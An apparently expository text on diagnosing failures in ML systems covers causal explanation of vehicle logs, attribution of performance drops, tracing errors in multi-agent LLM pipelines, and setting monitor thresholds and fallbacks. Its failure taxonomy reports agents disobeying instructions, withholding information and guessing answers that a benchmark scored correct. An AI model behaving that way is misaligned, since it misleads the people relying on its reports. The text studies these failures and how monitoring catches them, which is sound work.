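1. Find the intervals of interest. Simple rules mark when the car is braking, accelerating or turning. Relations such as "before", "during" and "overlaps" then combine these, for example to find braking during a turn.
2. Turn the numbers into qualitative values. Over each interval, a reading is increasing, decreasing, unchanged or unknown.
3. Propagate the values through a model of the car. The model consists of cells that hold values and rules that connect them. When a cell receives a value, the rules deduce values for neighbouring cells, from cause to effect or from effect to cause.
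4. Trace the deductions back. The program records what each value depends on and prints this record as the explanation.

One rule is that decreasing tyre pressure implies an increasing rate of wheel rotation. Low pressure brings the axle closer to the road, which reduces the wheel's effective radius, so the wheel has to turn faster to cover the same distance. Some rules should work only one way. For example, braking slows the wheels, but slowing wheels do not prove that someone braked, because the car might be going uphill.

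Gilpin used two models. The first covers the brakes, steering and engine, and can explain, for example, that hydraulic pressure rose because the driver braked. It can't explain a skid, so the second calculates the forces on the wheels. For a skid in which the rear wheels lost their grip, the second model inferred that friction at the rear tyres must have decreased, and therefore that the force pressing them onto the road must have too. Its output also described this as consistent with the accelerometer readings.

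A loss of friction isn't enough to show that the force pressing a tyre down has fallen, because friction also depends on the road surface. On ice, the rear wheels could lose their grip with no change in that force. The accelerometer readings can support the claim that weight moved off the rear wheels, but they don't rule out ice as part of the cause. Gilpin mentions a related limit. Because the two models are separate, the program can't determine whether a car slowed down because of its brakes, a hill or both.

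In Gilpin's example, the log can also be used to examine whether the driver or the driver-assistance system was responsible for a skid. The driver braked lightly, and the system also braked 0.06 seconds later. About 3.4 seconds after that, the driver braked much harder, and the wheel monitor registered a skid within 0.04 seconds. This order of events suggests that the driver's hard braking caused the skid, but it doesn't show whether the skid would have happened if the system hadn't braked earlier.

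### Telling actual causes from plausible ones

An explanation is faithful if it reports what actually produced the result, and merely plausible if it only fits what people expect. The lender's manager has a plausible explanation for the extra approvals, the spring campaign, but the replay shows that the campaign can explain at most two of the nine points.

A false explanation can be more convincing when it comes with numbers. Shapley shares add up to the total fall even when the causal graph is wrong, as the shares of 3.4 and 2.6 did in the flu example. Zhang and colleagues also tested a shortcut that finds the features whose distributions have changed, measures how much the model relies on each one, and scales the results to add up to the fall. The shortcut can never attribute any of the fall to a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes. In a recession, it could therefore list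 several features as causes and omit the real one.

A better test is to change the supposed cause and measure what happens.

| Method | How to check its answer | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Matching the time of a change | Undo that change alone and replay the same inputs | Another fault that has the same effect |
| Ranking suspects by lineage | Insert a known fault and see how high it ranks | Faults unlike the ones inserted |
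| Shapley shares | Create a known shift, and recalculate with other reasonable graphs | A cause that nobody recorded |
| Repairing components by hand | Build the improved component and measure the whole system again | Benefits that appear only when another component also improves |
| Explaining a vehicle log | Rerun the simulated drive without the stated cause, then produce a similar skid in another way | Differences between the simulation and a real car |

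Zhang and colleagues ran this kind of check on a model that predicts deaths in intensive care. They trained it on data from hospitals in the American Midwest, after deliberately removing many older patients, and applied it to hospitals in the South. Its Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted chance of death and the outcome, worsened by 0.0366. The method attributed 0.0108 of this, or 29.5%, to the difference in patients' ages. The researchers then trained a new model with older Midwestern patients added to the data, which reduced the fall in performance by 36.6%.

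The method found a cause that the researchers knew was there, and acting on it helped. The two percentages don't have to match, because retraining changes the model in other ways too. The result is therefore stronger evidence that age contributed to the fall in performance than it is for the exact share of the fall that age caused.

Gilpin's program has not had such a test. All four of her runs reproduced the same kind of skid, so they can't show whether the explanation would change if the cause did. An engineer could easily find out in the simulation by removing the assistance system's braking and keeping everything else the same, then restoring the braking and putting ice on the road.

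A replay can also miss a real cause when two faults overlap. Suppose the bureau renames its column and, on the same night, a new bug in the lender's code sets missed payments to zero. Neither fix alone lowers the approval rate, because restoring the column name leaves the bug producing zeros, and removing the bug leaves the column missing. An engineer who tests one fault at a time will therefore rule out both. The approval rate comes back down only when a replay undoes both faults.

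## Tracing failures among language-model agents

When the lender replays a day's applications with nothing changed, it gets the same approvals as before, so an engineer who replays them with a fix can attribute any difference to the fix. A pipeline of language-model agents may produce different results even when nothing has changed. Each agent is a language model that uses tools to work through a task in steps, and a multi-agent system divides the task among several agents, such as a planner, a researcher and a checker.

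In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) repeated, three times and with the same settings, each of 54 runs in which language-model agent systems had completed a web task. In 39 of the 54 cases, at least one repeat failed. Runs varied even though the researchers had set the model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, to zero. External conditions also varied, and in one case Wikipedia answered a request in the original run but refused it in a replay.

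Agents also pass each other free text, which is harder to check than a table. The sentence "The fee is 2%" is well formed even when it is false, and later agents may reason correctly from it for many steps before anyone notices the error.

### What a trace records

Suppose the lender uses agents to answer customers' emails. A borrower who owes £8,000 asks what it would cost to repay the whole loan today. The early repayment fee fell from 2% to 1% in January, so the right answer is £8,080.

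| Step | Agent | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planner | Asks the researcher for the early repayment fee and the balance |
| 2 | Researcher | Opens last year's policy and reports a fee of 2% |
| 3 | Researcher | Looks up the balance, £8,000 |
| 4 | Calculator | Works out 8,000 × 1.02 = £8,160 |
| 5 | Checker | Repeats the sum and approves it |
| 6 | Writer | Emails the customer a figure of £8,160 |

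The arithmetic is right and no tool returned an error. The mistake at step 2 becomes visible only when someone compares the email with the current policy.

The table is a shortened trace, which is the ordered record of a run. In a full trace, Luan and colleagues record the messages sent, the settings and the reply for each model call, and the tool's name, the arguments and the result for each tool call. They also record which earlier steps each step depends on, so a trace serves the same purpose for agents as lineage does for a data pipeline.

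Checking only the final answer can miss a failure. Naveed and colleagues list loops, unnecessary tool calls, invalid arguments, half-finished tasks and correct answers reached through an unsafe action. In an example from Luan and colleagues, agents had to find how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve from 2014 to 2023, but the pages they retrieved didn't contain the weather records. In one rerun, the agents answered 30% anyway, while acknowledging that they relied on general historical patterns, and the benchmark scored this as correct. In two other attempts, the agents reported that they could not determine the rate, and the benchmark scored both as failures.

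### Kinds of failure

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) classifies the failures in 1,642 traces from seven multi-agent frameworks into 14 types in three categories. The frameworks include ChatDev and MetaGPT, which imitate software companies, and Magentic-One, in which a lead agent plans and delegates the work. The shares are of all recorded failures, and one trace can contain several.

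| Category | Share | Types |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | Repeating steps (15.7%), not knowing when to stop (12.4%), disobeying the task's instructions (11.8%), losing the conversation history (2.8%), disobeying the agent's role (1.5%) |
| Misalignment between agents | 32.4% | Acting against the agent's own reasoning (13.2%), drifting off the task (7.4%), not asking for clarification (6.8%), restarting the conversation (2.2%), ignoring another agent's input (1.9%), withholding information (0.9%) |
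| Verification | 23.5% | Checking incorrectly (9.1%), checking incompletely or not at all (8.2%), stopping too early (6.2%) |

The middle category makes communication look like a bigger problem than it is. Almost two-thirds of the failures in it are cases where an agent acts against its own reasoning or drifts off the task, which can also happen when an agent works alone.

Three people who labelled 15 traces reached a kappa of 0.88. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

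kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A language model then labelled traces at scale. Its labels matched the human labels 94% of the time, but its kappa was only 0.77. These figures imply a chance agreement of about 74%, which is high because most types of failure are absent from most traces. The shares also depend on the sample. In an earlier version of the study with over 200 traces, quoted in *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the three categories had shares of 41.8%, 36.9% and 21.3%.

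The taxonomy helps in deciding what to watch for. In the lender's trace, step 5 would count as an incomplete check. But the shares don't show how often each type causes a task to fail, since an agent can repeat a step and still finish the task.

### Finding the agent and the step

Failure attribution means naming the part, and where possible the step, that caused a failure. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark for this, Who&When. It contains 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. The logs of 126 runs are fairly short and come from teams that an algorithm assembled. The other 58 are longer and come from a system that people designed.

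For each log, annotators named the decisive step and the agent that took it. The decisive step is the earliest one whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Three annotators divided the logs between them and marked the cases they were unsure about. They then settled those cases together, and afterwards checked one another's labels. The annotators worked from the logs and did not rerun the systems, so the labels are judgements about whether a correction would have prevented the failure.

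Zhang and colleagues tried three ways of asking a language model for the answer:

- All at once: the model gets the whole log and names the agent and the step.
- Step by step: the model gets one more step at a time and stops when it decides that the decisive error has occurred.
- Binary search: the model chooses the half of the log that contains the error, then the half of that half, and so on. A log of 64 steps takes six choices.

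The best method identified the agent responsible for a failure 53.5% of the time, but the highest accuracy for identifying the responsible step was only 14.2%, and some methods did worse than guessing. Examining all the steps at once worked better for finding the agent, while examining them one at a time worked better for finding the step.

These scores are now out of date. Methods published earlier in 2026 named the right agent in about 77% of cases. *SIRCA* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports some of the highest scores for naming the right step, up to 51.6% on the short logs and 31.0% on the long ones. Its method starts from a user's complaint, or from the failed result if nobody complained, and works backwards. A language model labels each suspect step as introducing the error, passing it on or making it visible. In the lender's trace, those would be steps 2, 4 and 6. The model then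 proposes repairs and, without running them, estimates whether each would have resolved the complaint.

Stronger models did not clearly do better. Jiang and colleagues tested five, and the one that scored best on the short logs came fourth on the long ones. However, there were only 58 long logs, and the best and worst models on them were just five correct answers apart (18 and 13).

Some of the difficulty comes from choosing between neighbouring steps. When Jiang and colleagues also accepted answers that were one step off, the older methods gained an average of 22 percentage points on the short logs. On the long logs they gained less than 7, so most of the wrong answers there were more than one step off.

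Newer benchmarks have different weaknesses. *Who&When Pro*, a 2026 successor with 12,326 failures, starts from successful runs. Its builders replay a run up to some step and insert an error. They keep the result only if the task then fails, as *ReCast* (2026) explains, so the position of the error is certain. But *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found cues in the benchmark that can reveal the label. On another benchmark, a simple classifier that read one turn at a time tied with GPT-4.1 overall, doing better on inserted errors but worse on natural ones. A high score on inserted errors may therefore be weak evidence that a method can find the mistakes agents make on their own.

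Judges that can run code have an advantage over those that can only read. *Verifying the Verifiers* tests judges that decide whether a failure was the agent's fault or came from a defective task. The best judge could run code and tests in an isolated copy of the environment, and it agreed with human labels at a kappa of 0.833. Weaker judges tended to blame the task and invent plausible defences of the agent. The benefit of running code varied between models.

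### Replaying a run with one step corrected

A replay can test an attribution directly:

1. Record every model call and tool call in the failed run.
2. Choose a suspect step and write a replacement for it.
3. Restart the system, but return the recorded result for each call before that step. Stop if a request doesn't match the recorded one.
4. Insert the replacement and let the agents carry on live.
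5. Repeat the live part several times, because it can go differently each time.
6. Repeat the whole procedure with the original step in place of the replacement.

The last stage matters because some runs would have succeeded on a second try anyway. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, call it a placebo and calculate

effect = success rate with the replacement − success rate with the original step

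Suppose the lender tries this on three steps of its trace, with five continuations each.

| Step | Replacement | Correct with replacement | Correct with original step | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The planner asks for the fee "in force today" | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 | +40 points |
| 2 | The researcher opens the current policy | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +80 points |
| 5 | The checker looks up the date of the policy | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +80 points |

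When the replay restarts from step 1, the researcher searches again and sometimes finds the right policy by luck. Without the placebo, changing step 1 would look as good as changing step 5. Five continuations are also very few. If the new wording at step 1 made no difference, six successes in ten runs would still split at least this favourably about a quarter of the time.

Luan and colleagues tested replay on 536 failed runs from three frameworks. Restarting the task up to three times repaired 6.9% of them. Their method uses rules and a language model to check each step for four symptoms: breaking a constraint, repeating earlier work, ignoring an unresolved error, and acting inconsistently with the plan. When it finds one, it replays the run to that point and adds an instruction to fix the problem. A single such correction repaired 20.2% of the failures, compared with 3.7% for a correction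 at a random step and 1.3% for one at the last step. The targeted corrections also came with more specific instructions, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from choosing the right step.

Canale and Soulis gave 13 recent models a harder task, in which each model received the full trace of a failed run from a simulated online shop and could replace one action. The best, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points over the placebo across 62 failures. None of the differences between models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and five of the failures were not repaired by any model. The researchers chose failures that recurred reliably in a fully repeatable environment, which makes effects easier to measure than on the open web.

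A model's agreement with other models was a poor predictor of its success at repairs. GPT-6 Astra chose the most popular step in 87% of cases, more often than any other model, but ranked eighth on repairs.

Four of the models also had to catch the mistake during the run, before an irreversible action such as a refund and without knowing whether the run would fail. Three did about as well as they had after the run. GPT-6.1 Sol's score fell from 45.2 points to 30.6, partly because it often intervened too early by making the agent read something, and the agent could repeat its mistake later.

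Replay takes a lot of computation. The failed runs in Canale and Soulis's test had 66 steps on average. Trying one replacement at each step of a run that long, with five continuations for the replacement and five for the placebo, would take 660 partial runs. *Knowledge-Based Zero-Replay Debugging of Multi-Agent LLM Traces* (2026) calls this prohibitive at production scale and proposes predicting which steps are worth replaying. *DoVer* (2025) also narrows the search, using a model to suggest suspect steps and testing only those.

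Replay also needs an environment that engineers can restore or imitate. The lender can rerun its researcher against a copy of the policy folder, but the writer must not email the customer again. When nobody can restore the environment, an estimate like that of Jiang and colleagues may be the only option, but the model may be wrong about what its repair would have done.

### Whether one step is decisive

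In the lender's trace, correcting either step 2 or step 5 fixes the answer. Under the Who&When definition, step 2 is the decisive step because it is earlier. If more replays confirmed that a better request at step 1 would also have been enough, the same definition would make the planner responsible, although it had made no mistake. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) avoids this problem by separating the decisive step from the origin, the earliest step at which the run went off course in a way that led to the failure.

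The choice also depends on the lender's goal. To find out how the wrong fee got in, the lender should look at step 2. To prevent similar mistakes, it may do better to improve the checker, which could then catch other outdated documents.

One of Canale and Soulis's cases shows the same thing in a recorded run. An agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries but failed because a required email was missing or incomplete. Seven models corrected the email at step 43, and all five continuations then succeeded, compared with one of five for the placebo. Two others went back to step 34 and had the agent look up a particular order, and three of five continuations succeeded, compared with none. Another changed a refund at step 42, and all five continuations failed, although three of five had succeeded with the original refund.

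*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) argues that there is often no single right answer to which step caused a failure. Three experts marked every step that contributed to the failure in each of 289 logs, and they disagreed in up to about 60% of cases. For example, an analyst who expects the agents to search the web first blames a different step from an analyst who is happy for them to start with code. The paper concludes that the low scores on Who&When come mainly from its use of a single label for each failure. Sampling a model's answer several times recovered much of what the experts had found.

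That conclusion probably goes too far. Their experts had no shared guidance on which steps to blame, which makes disagreement more likely. People agree more often when the question is narrower. Annotators in *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) reached a kappa of 0.91 on the critical step in customer service runs averaging 29 steps, and 0.67 in coding runs averaging 120. Sampling several answers also gives a model more chances to match one of several labels. But the criticism applies to long runs, where agreement is lower and a model may lose marks for a reasonable answer.

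Some failures have no single decisive step. If the researcher had also reported the wrong balance, replaying one correction at a time would wrongly rule out both steps as causes, as it did with the lender's two overlapping faults. *AgentEval* (2026) found that its method identified the wrong cause in 28% of cases, and that 41% of those errors involved separate upstream failures that converged at one step.

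Jiang and colleagues tested this harder problem on 50 runs from telecommunications work, each with one or more labelled causes. Their method found on average 36% of the causes in each run, and only about 20% of the steps it named were right. An engineer could use such a list to choose which steps to replay, but it is too inaccurate to guide repairs.

### Monitoring agents in production

According to Naveed and colleagues, teams that monitor agents measure whether the task was completed, how many steps it took, whether the tool calls were valid, and whether the actions were safe and served the goal. They also track how long each run takes, how often tools fail and how much the model calls cost. For generative AI, the evidence that such monitoring works comes mostly from practitioners' own publications and vendors' claims.

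Caps on steps, retries and spending can stop some common failures without interpreting any messages. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* cites a catalogue of 63 incidents from deployed agents, including runaway loops, endless retries and runs that exceeded their budget for tokens, the units of text that providers charge for. Caps catch all three kinds of failure, but they have to leave room for difficult tasks, since a long run hasn't necessarily failed.

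None of those limits would have caught the lender's outdated policy, because the run was short and cheap and every tool call was valid. For systems that look up documents before answering, Naveed and colleagues recommend measuring search quality separately from answer quality. In the lender's case, checking that each retrieved policy was the version in force would have caught the error at step 2, before the false fee reached the calculator.

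A language model that judges completed runs can look for less predictable mistakes. InfoQ's *AI in Production* (2026) reports that a panel of practitioners recommended continuous evaluation after deployment. But a judge that receives only the customer's question and the final email cannot tell that £8,160 is wrong. It needs the trace and access to the current policy, and even then it could make the checker's mistake of only repeating the calculation. The lender could test the judge by inserting last year's policy into some old runs and counting how many of these it catches and how many correct runs it rejects.

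## Setting alarms, choosing responses and measuring the benefit

Suppose that one input in 1,000 is dangerous and a monitor rejects 95% of the dangerous inputs and 2% of the safe ones. Out of 100,000 inputs, 100 are dangerous, and the monitor rejects 95 of them. It also rejects 1,998 of the 99,900 safe inputs. Only 95 of the 2,093 rejected inputs, or 4.5%, are dangerous.

Bayes' rule gives the general formula. If π is the share of inputs that are dangerous, then

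share of alarms that are real = π × catch rate / (π × catch rate + (1 − π) × false alarm rate)

The same monitor's alarms would be real 84% of the time if 10% of inputs were dangerous, and 98% of the time if half were. A test set in which half the cases are failures therefore makes the alarms look far more reliable than they will be in use.

*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) uses this formula to guarantee that at least a certain share of a robot's failure alarms are real. Its method sets a minimum catch rate and a maximum false alarm rate. The engineer combines these with a lower bound on the robot's failure rate, so the exact failure rate isn't needed.

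### Where to put the threshold

Most monitors produce a score and raise an alarm when it crosses a threshold. A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but also catches fewer true cases, so a calculation that lowers only the false alarm rate overstates the benefit of a stricter threshold, as *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) points out. The table adds two invented thresholds to the opening example.

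| Threshold | Dangerous inputs caught (of 100) | Safe inputs rejected (of 99,900) | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 80 | 100 | 44% |
| Medium | 95 | 1,998 | 4.5% |
| Loose | 99 | 9,990 | 1.0% |

The medium threshold may still be the best choice, even though fewer than one in twenty of its alarms is real. It catches 15 more dangerous inputs than the strict threshold and raises 1,898 more false alarms, or about 127 for each extra catch. Going from the medium to the loose threshold adds 1,998 false alarms for each extra catch.

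Suppose a false alarm makes a clerk at the lender spend three minutes on a sound application, and a dangerous input leads to a bad loan that loses £2,000. The medium threshold requires about six hours of work for each extra bad loan it prevents, which is worthwhile. The loose one requires about 100 hours, which probably isn't. If each false alarm instead made a car brake hard on a motorway, even the medium threshold might be too loose.

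The false alarm rate for one check can also understate the risk when a monitor checks repeatedly. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) therefore defines false alarm risk as the chance of at least one alarm during a safe sequence. With a 2% rate per check and 50 independent checks, that chance is 1 − 0.98^50 ≈ 64%. Successive images from a car's camera are not independent, so the chance would probably be lower there, but still well above 2%.

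A threshold can also stop working when conditions change. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) compares fixed and continually updated thresholds for monitors of simulated robots, with a target of false alarms on about 10% of successful runs. With a fixed threshold, the false-alarm rate ranged from 8% to 23%, depending on the set of tasks. Updating the threshold kept the rate at 8% to 9%, except when several conditions changed together, which raised it to between 19% and 37%.

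The updates had to use only successful runs. When the system also updated the threshold after failed runs, false alarms fell to 0.5%, but the monitor flagged only 29% of failures, compared with 94% before. The failed runs had shifted the threshold until the monitor treated most failures as normal.

On a real robot, the researchers had only five runs for setting the threshold, too few to guarantee the target false alarm rate of 10%. With *n* successful runs, the lowest rate the conformal rule can guarantee is 1/(*n* + 1), which is 17% for five runs and 10% for nine.

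### What the system does after an alarm

The cost of a false alarm depends on the response, so engineers need to choose the two together.

| Response | Time it needs | Safe alternative it needs | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject the input | Almost none | Another input soon, or a recent value that still holds | Many inputs in a row are bad |
| Switch to a simpler, verified controller | Enough for the backup to keep the system safe | A backup that works from the current state | Both controllers depend on the same faulty sensor |
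| Stop safely | The time to brake or land | A place where stopping is safer than continuing | The car is in a fast motorway lane |
| Roll back the model or data | Usually minutes or hours | An earlier version that works with today's inputs | The fault lies in something else |
| Call a person | Seconds at best, often much longer | A state in which the system can wait | More cases arrive than people can review |

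Restoring last week's feature table would help the lender with the false zeros, but rolling back the model would not, because the old model would read the same zeros. Referring inputs to a person works better for the lender than for the car, because a loan application can wait until the afternoon. But at three minutes each, reviewing the 2,093 rejected inputs in the opening example would take 105 hours, and fewer than five of those hours would be spent on dangerous inputs.

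According to Naveed and colleagues, the automated responses in use are mainly guardrails, which block or change an output, and automatic retraining. Both usually carry out a fixed action whatever the cause. At the lender, retraining on the faulty records could make things worse, since a new model can't use a feature that is zero for everyone to predict who will default. Naveed and colleagues suggest first recommending a new response to operators, then letting the system carry it out with human approval, and fully automating it only once it has proved correct.

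The second response in the table has a standard design, the Simplex architecture. Engineers originally used it to test new controllers safely and to update systems while they ran. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts. A high-performance controller, which may be a neural network, normally runs the system but has no guarantee of safety. A simple, safe controller serves as the backup, and a monitor switches control between the two.

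The monitor must switch while the safe controller can still prevent the accident. Suppose a car travels at speed *v*, the safe controller brakes at a rate *a*, and up to *t* seconds pass between the danger appearing and the brakes acting. The monitor has to switch at a distance of at least

*v* × *t* + *v*² / (2*a*)

At 20 metres per second, with braking at 6 m/s² and a delay of 0.2 seconds, the car needs 4 + 33.3 = 37.3 metres to stop, so a correct alarm at 30 metres comes too late. Adding a margin for uncertainty makes switching to the safe controller safer but also more frequent, and *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) notes that this controller may perform worse than the one it replaces.

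The calculation requires the correct distance to the obstacle. If the monitor relies on a vision model that has missed a pedestrian, it will leave the high-performance controller in charge. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) therefore applies the design to perception. It uses different algorithms or kinds of sensor, because identical copies would share design mistakes. It also lets the safe and learned parts exchange information, as the earlier Neural Simplex did for low-level control to reduce unnecessary switches.

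Acting on alarms can do more harm than good even when most of them are correct. *RESCUE* (2026) calculates whether a robot should stop an attempt and start again when its monitor raises an alarm. In one test, 13.7% of attempts failed. The monitor detected 87.9% of these and raised false alarms on 7.25% of the successful attempts, so about two-thirds of its alarms were correct. Restarting at each alarm was still worse overall than ignoring the alarms, and would have helped only if the false alarm rate had been below 1.01%.

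A correct alarm came at step 133 on average and saved only the remaining steps of a failing attempt. A false alarm ended an attempt that would have succeeded, and successful attempts outnumbered failed ones six to one. An earlier alarm or a less disruptive response, such as slowing down to check again, would raise the break-even rate.

### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, measure a monitor by what happens to the whole system after each prediction. The safety return *S* adds up the safety scores of everything that follows, and the mission return *M* adds up the progress made. Let *f* stand for the model alone, *f* + *m* for the model with its monitor, and *f*\* for a model that is always right. The three measures are averages over the situations the system may meet:

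- safety gain = average of *S*(*f* + *m*) − *S*(*f*)
- residual hazard = average of *S*(*f*\*) − *S*(*f* + *m*)
- availability cost = average of *M*(*f*) − *M*(*f* + *m*)

The safety gain is the danger that the monitor removes, and the residual hazard is the danger that remains. Their sum is the danger from the model without a monitor. With suitable scaling, the safety gain lies between −1 and 1 and is negative if the monitor makes the system less safe.

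Engineers can rarely calculate everything that follows from a prediction. Dario and colleagues therefore use a simpler version in which each of *n* test images counts once:

- safety gain = wrong predictions rejected / *n*
- residual hazard = wrong predictions accepted / *n*
- availability cost = right predictions rejected / *n*

In the opening example, these come to 0.00095, 0.00005 and 0.01998. The safety gain is small because it is a share of all inputs, but it is 95% of the total hazard of 0.001. It can't be negative because these formulas assume that rejecting an image is always safe.

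### The runway experiment

Dario and colleagues applied these measures to the model that finds runways in pictures from a landing aircraft. They trained the model, a small object detector called YOLOv5-n, on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 other runways, with one runway in each image. A detection counted as correct only if its overlap with the true outline was at least 70% of the area the two covered together. An image counted as an error if it had even one missed or false detection.

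The model got 20.2% of the images wrong. Three monitors checked each image in series: limits on the aircraft's position and attitude (the design domain), image statistics, and boxes around the model's internal values. The last two columns of the table are derived from the published results.

| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Share of errors caught | Share of all images rejected |
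|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Design domain | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 23% | 21% |
| Image statistics | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 20% | 19% |
| Boxes | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 20% | 11% |
| Design domain and image statistics | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.275 | 37% | 35% |
| Design domain and boxes | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.203 | 37% | 28% |
| Image statistics and boxes | 0.071 | 0.131 | 0.202 | 35% | 27% |
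| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 48% | 41% |

A monitor that rejected images at random would catch, on average, a share of errors equal to the share of images it rejected. The design domain and image statistics monitors did hardly better than this on this test set, while the boxes did almost twice as well. Adding image statistics to the other two monitors raised the safety gain by 0.023 and the availability cost by 0.108, a loss of 4.7 correct predictions for each extra error caught. The images that the other two had accepted contained correct predictions and errors in about the same ratio, so rejecting some of them at random would have done as well.

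This is a little unfair to the design-domain monitor, which is designed to reject images taken outside the stated conditions even if the model can handle them. Each such rejection counts as an availability cost. An aircraft on a normal approach should mostly stay within those conditions, so the availability cost in service could be much lower.

Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors complement one another because combining them gave nearly the sum of their separate gains. But the three separate gains add up to 0.127, while the combination gained 0.097, and monitors that rejected images independently at random would show a similar pattern. The results on damaged images are stronger evidence that the monitors complement one another.

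For the second test, the researchers applied five kinds of corruption, each at three levels, to every image. The position and attitude data stayed the same, so the design-domain monitor could not detect the corruption, and the researchers tested only the other two monitors. Each pair of figures in the table gives the safety gain and the availability cost as percentages of all images.

| Corruption and level | Model wrong | Image statistics | Boxes | Both |
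|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness 1 | 28.1 | 23.8 / 57.2 | 6.6 / 8.5 | 24.8 / 58.9 |
| Brightness 2 | 45.1 | 44.6 / 53.7 | 12.8 / 9.0 | 44.7 / 53.9 |
| Brightness 3 | 60.5 | 60.5 / 39.5 | 20.4 / 9.8 | 60.5 / 39.5 |
| Defocus blur 1 | 24.6 | 7.3 / 26.7 | 5.5 / 8.2 | 10.5 / 31.7 |
| Defocus blur 2 | 42.1 | 42.1 / 57.9 | 9.4 / 11.6 | 42.1 / 57.9 |
| Defocus blur 3 | 61.6 | 61.6 / 38.4 | 13.0 / 15.4 | 61.6 / 38.4 |
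| Fog 1 | 24.2 | 8.9 / 31.1 | 5.0 / 7.6 | 11.5 / 35.1 |
| Fog 2 | 26.1 | 19.9 / 58.7 | 5.7 / 8.6 | 21.1 / 60.2 |
| Fog 3 | 29.3 | 28.1 / 66.6 | 8.0 / 9.0 | 28.4 / 67.2 |
| Frosted blur 1 | 27.2 | 5.2 / 14.4 | 4.9 / 9.2 | 8.9 / 21.8 |
| Frosted blur 2 | 38.6 | 6.0 / 13.4 | 6.2 / 10.8 | 11.2 / 21.4 |
| Frosted blur 3 | 40.7 | 28.4 / 43.3 | 8.3 / 10.4 | 30.6 / 46.0 |
| Gaussian noise 1 | 31.9 | 31.9 / 67.9 | 3.9 / 11.4 | 31.9 / 67.9 |
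| Gaussian noise 2 | 60.0 | 60.0 / 40.0 | 3.7 / 14.6 | 60.0 / 40.0 |
| Gaussian noise 3 | 81.6 | 81.6 / 18.4 | 4.7 / 8.5 | 81.6 / 18.4 |

In seven of the fifteen conditions, the image statistics rejected at least 98% of the images. Rejecting so many images catches nearly every error, but at the mildest level of noise it also discards correct predictions for two-thirds of the images. Dario and colleagues consider this acceptable because such damage is rare. Their judgement is reasonable if the pilot or another instrument can take over the landing.

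The boxes did worse than random rejection on noisy images. At the highest noise level, they rejected 13% of the images but caught only 6% of the errors. The noise probably made the detector miss many runways, so the boxes had no detections to check. This result supports placing the image statistics before the boxes.

For undamaged images, though, the full combination missed more than half of the errors and rejected 39% of the correct predictions. Dario and colleagues conclude that availability is still too low for safety-critical use.

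### How a test can flatter a monitor

The runway experiment treats each image separately, but the outcome of a journey depends on the whole sequence of images. Guerin and colleagues simulated a car on a city street where a pedestrian steps out from between parked cars. A monitor checked each image's contrast and whether detected objects appeared too suddenly, and any alarm stopped the car. They ran the scene 53 times, for up to 220 frames each, with twelve kinds of image damage.

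| What the test counts | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector errors, image by image | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Accidents and driving time | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

The monitor caught three-quarters of the errors in individual images with little downside, but over whole journeys it prevented half of the accidents and cut driving time by 80%. An alarm ended the run, so one false alarm near the start eliminated all the frames after it. The simulated car also stopped instantly, so a real car, which needs some distance to brake, would probably have avoided fewer accidents.

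Tests can also leave out the risk of the fallback. Guerin and colleagues studied a drone that has to make an emergency landing. A vision model proposes landing zones, a monitor rejects those it classifies as unsafe, and if none remains, the drone opens a parachute where it is. On 420 images, the safety gain was 0.805 when the researchers counted only the unsafe zones that the monitor rejected. When they compared where the drone would land with and without the monitor, the gain was 0.108. For some images it was negative, because the monitor rejected a good zone and left only worse options.

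The base rate makes this risk larger. Suppose that a dangerous input in the opening example leads to a crash 10% of the time, and that the response to every alarm is a sudden stop, which itself causes a crash 0.5% of the time. Catching 95 dangerous inputs prevents 9.5 crashes, while 2,093 sudden stops cause 10.5. The monitor makes the system slightly more dangerous, even though a stop is twenty times safer than a dangerous input. In general, it improves safety only if

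risk of the fallback < share of alarms that are real × risk of a dangerous input

which here means below 0.45%.

Testing a threshold on the same failures used to choose it also overstates the catch rate. If an engineer has 20 recorded failures and sets the threshold just low enough to catch the least obvious one, the catch rate on those failures is 100%. But a new failure of the same kind has a 1 in 21 chance of being less obvious than all 20, so the expected catch rate on new failures is about 95%. With five recorded failures, it is about 83%. Naveed and colleagues recommend checking the threshold on data from a later period and reviewing a sample of the cases that raised no alarm for missed failures.

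New failures may also be of a different kind. Engineers often insert faults because real ones are rare, and the result can depend heavily on which faults they choose. Dario and colleagues' image statistics would have caught every error at all three levels if they had tested only noise, but 16% of errors if they had tested only the middle level of frosted blur.

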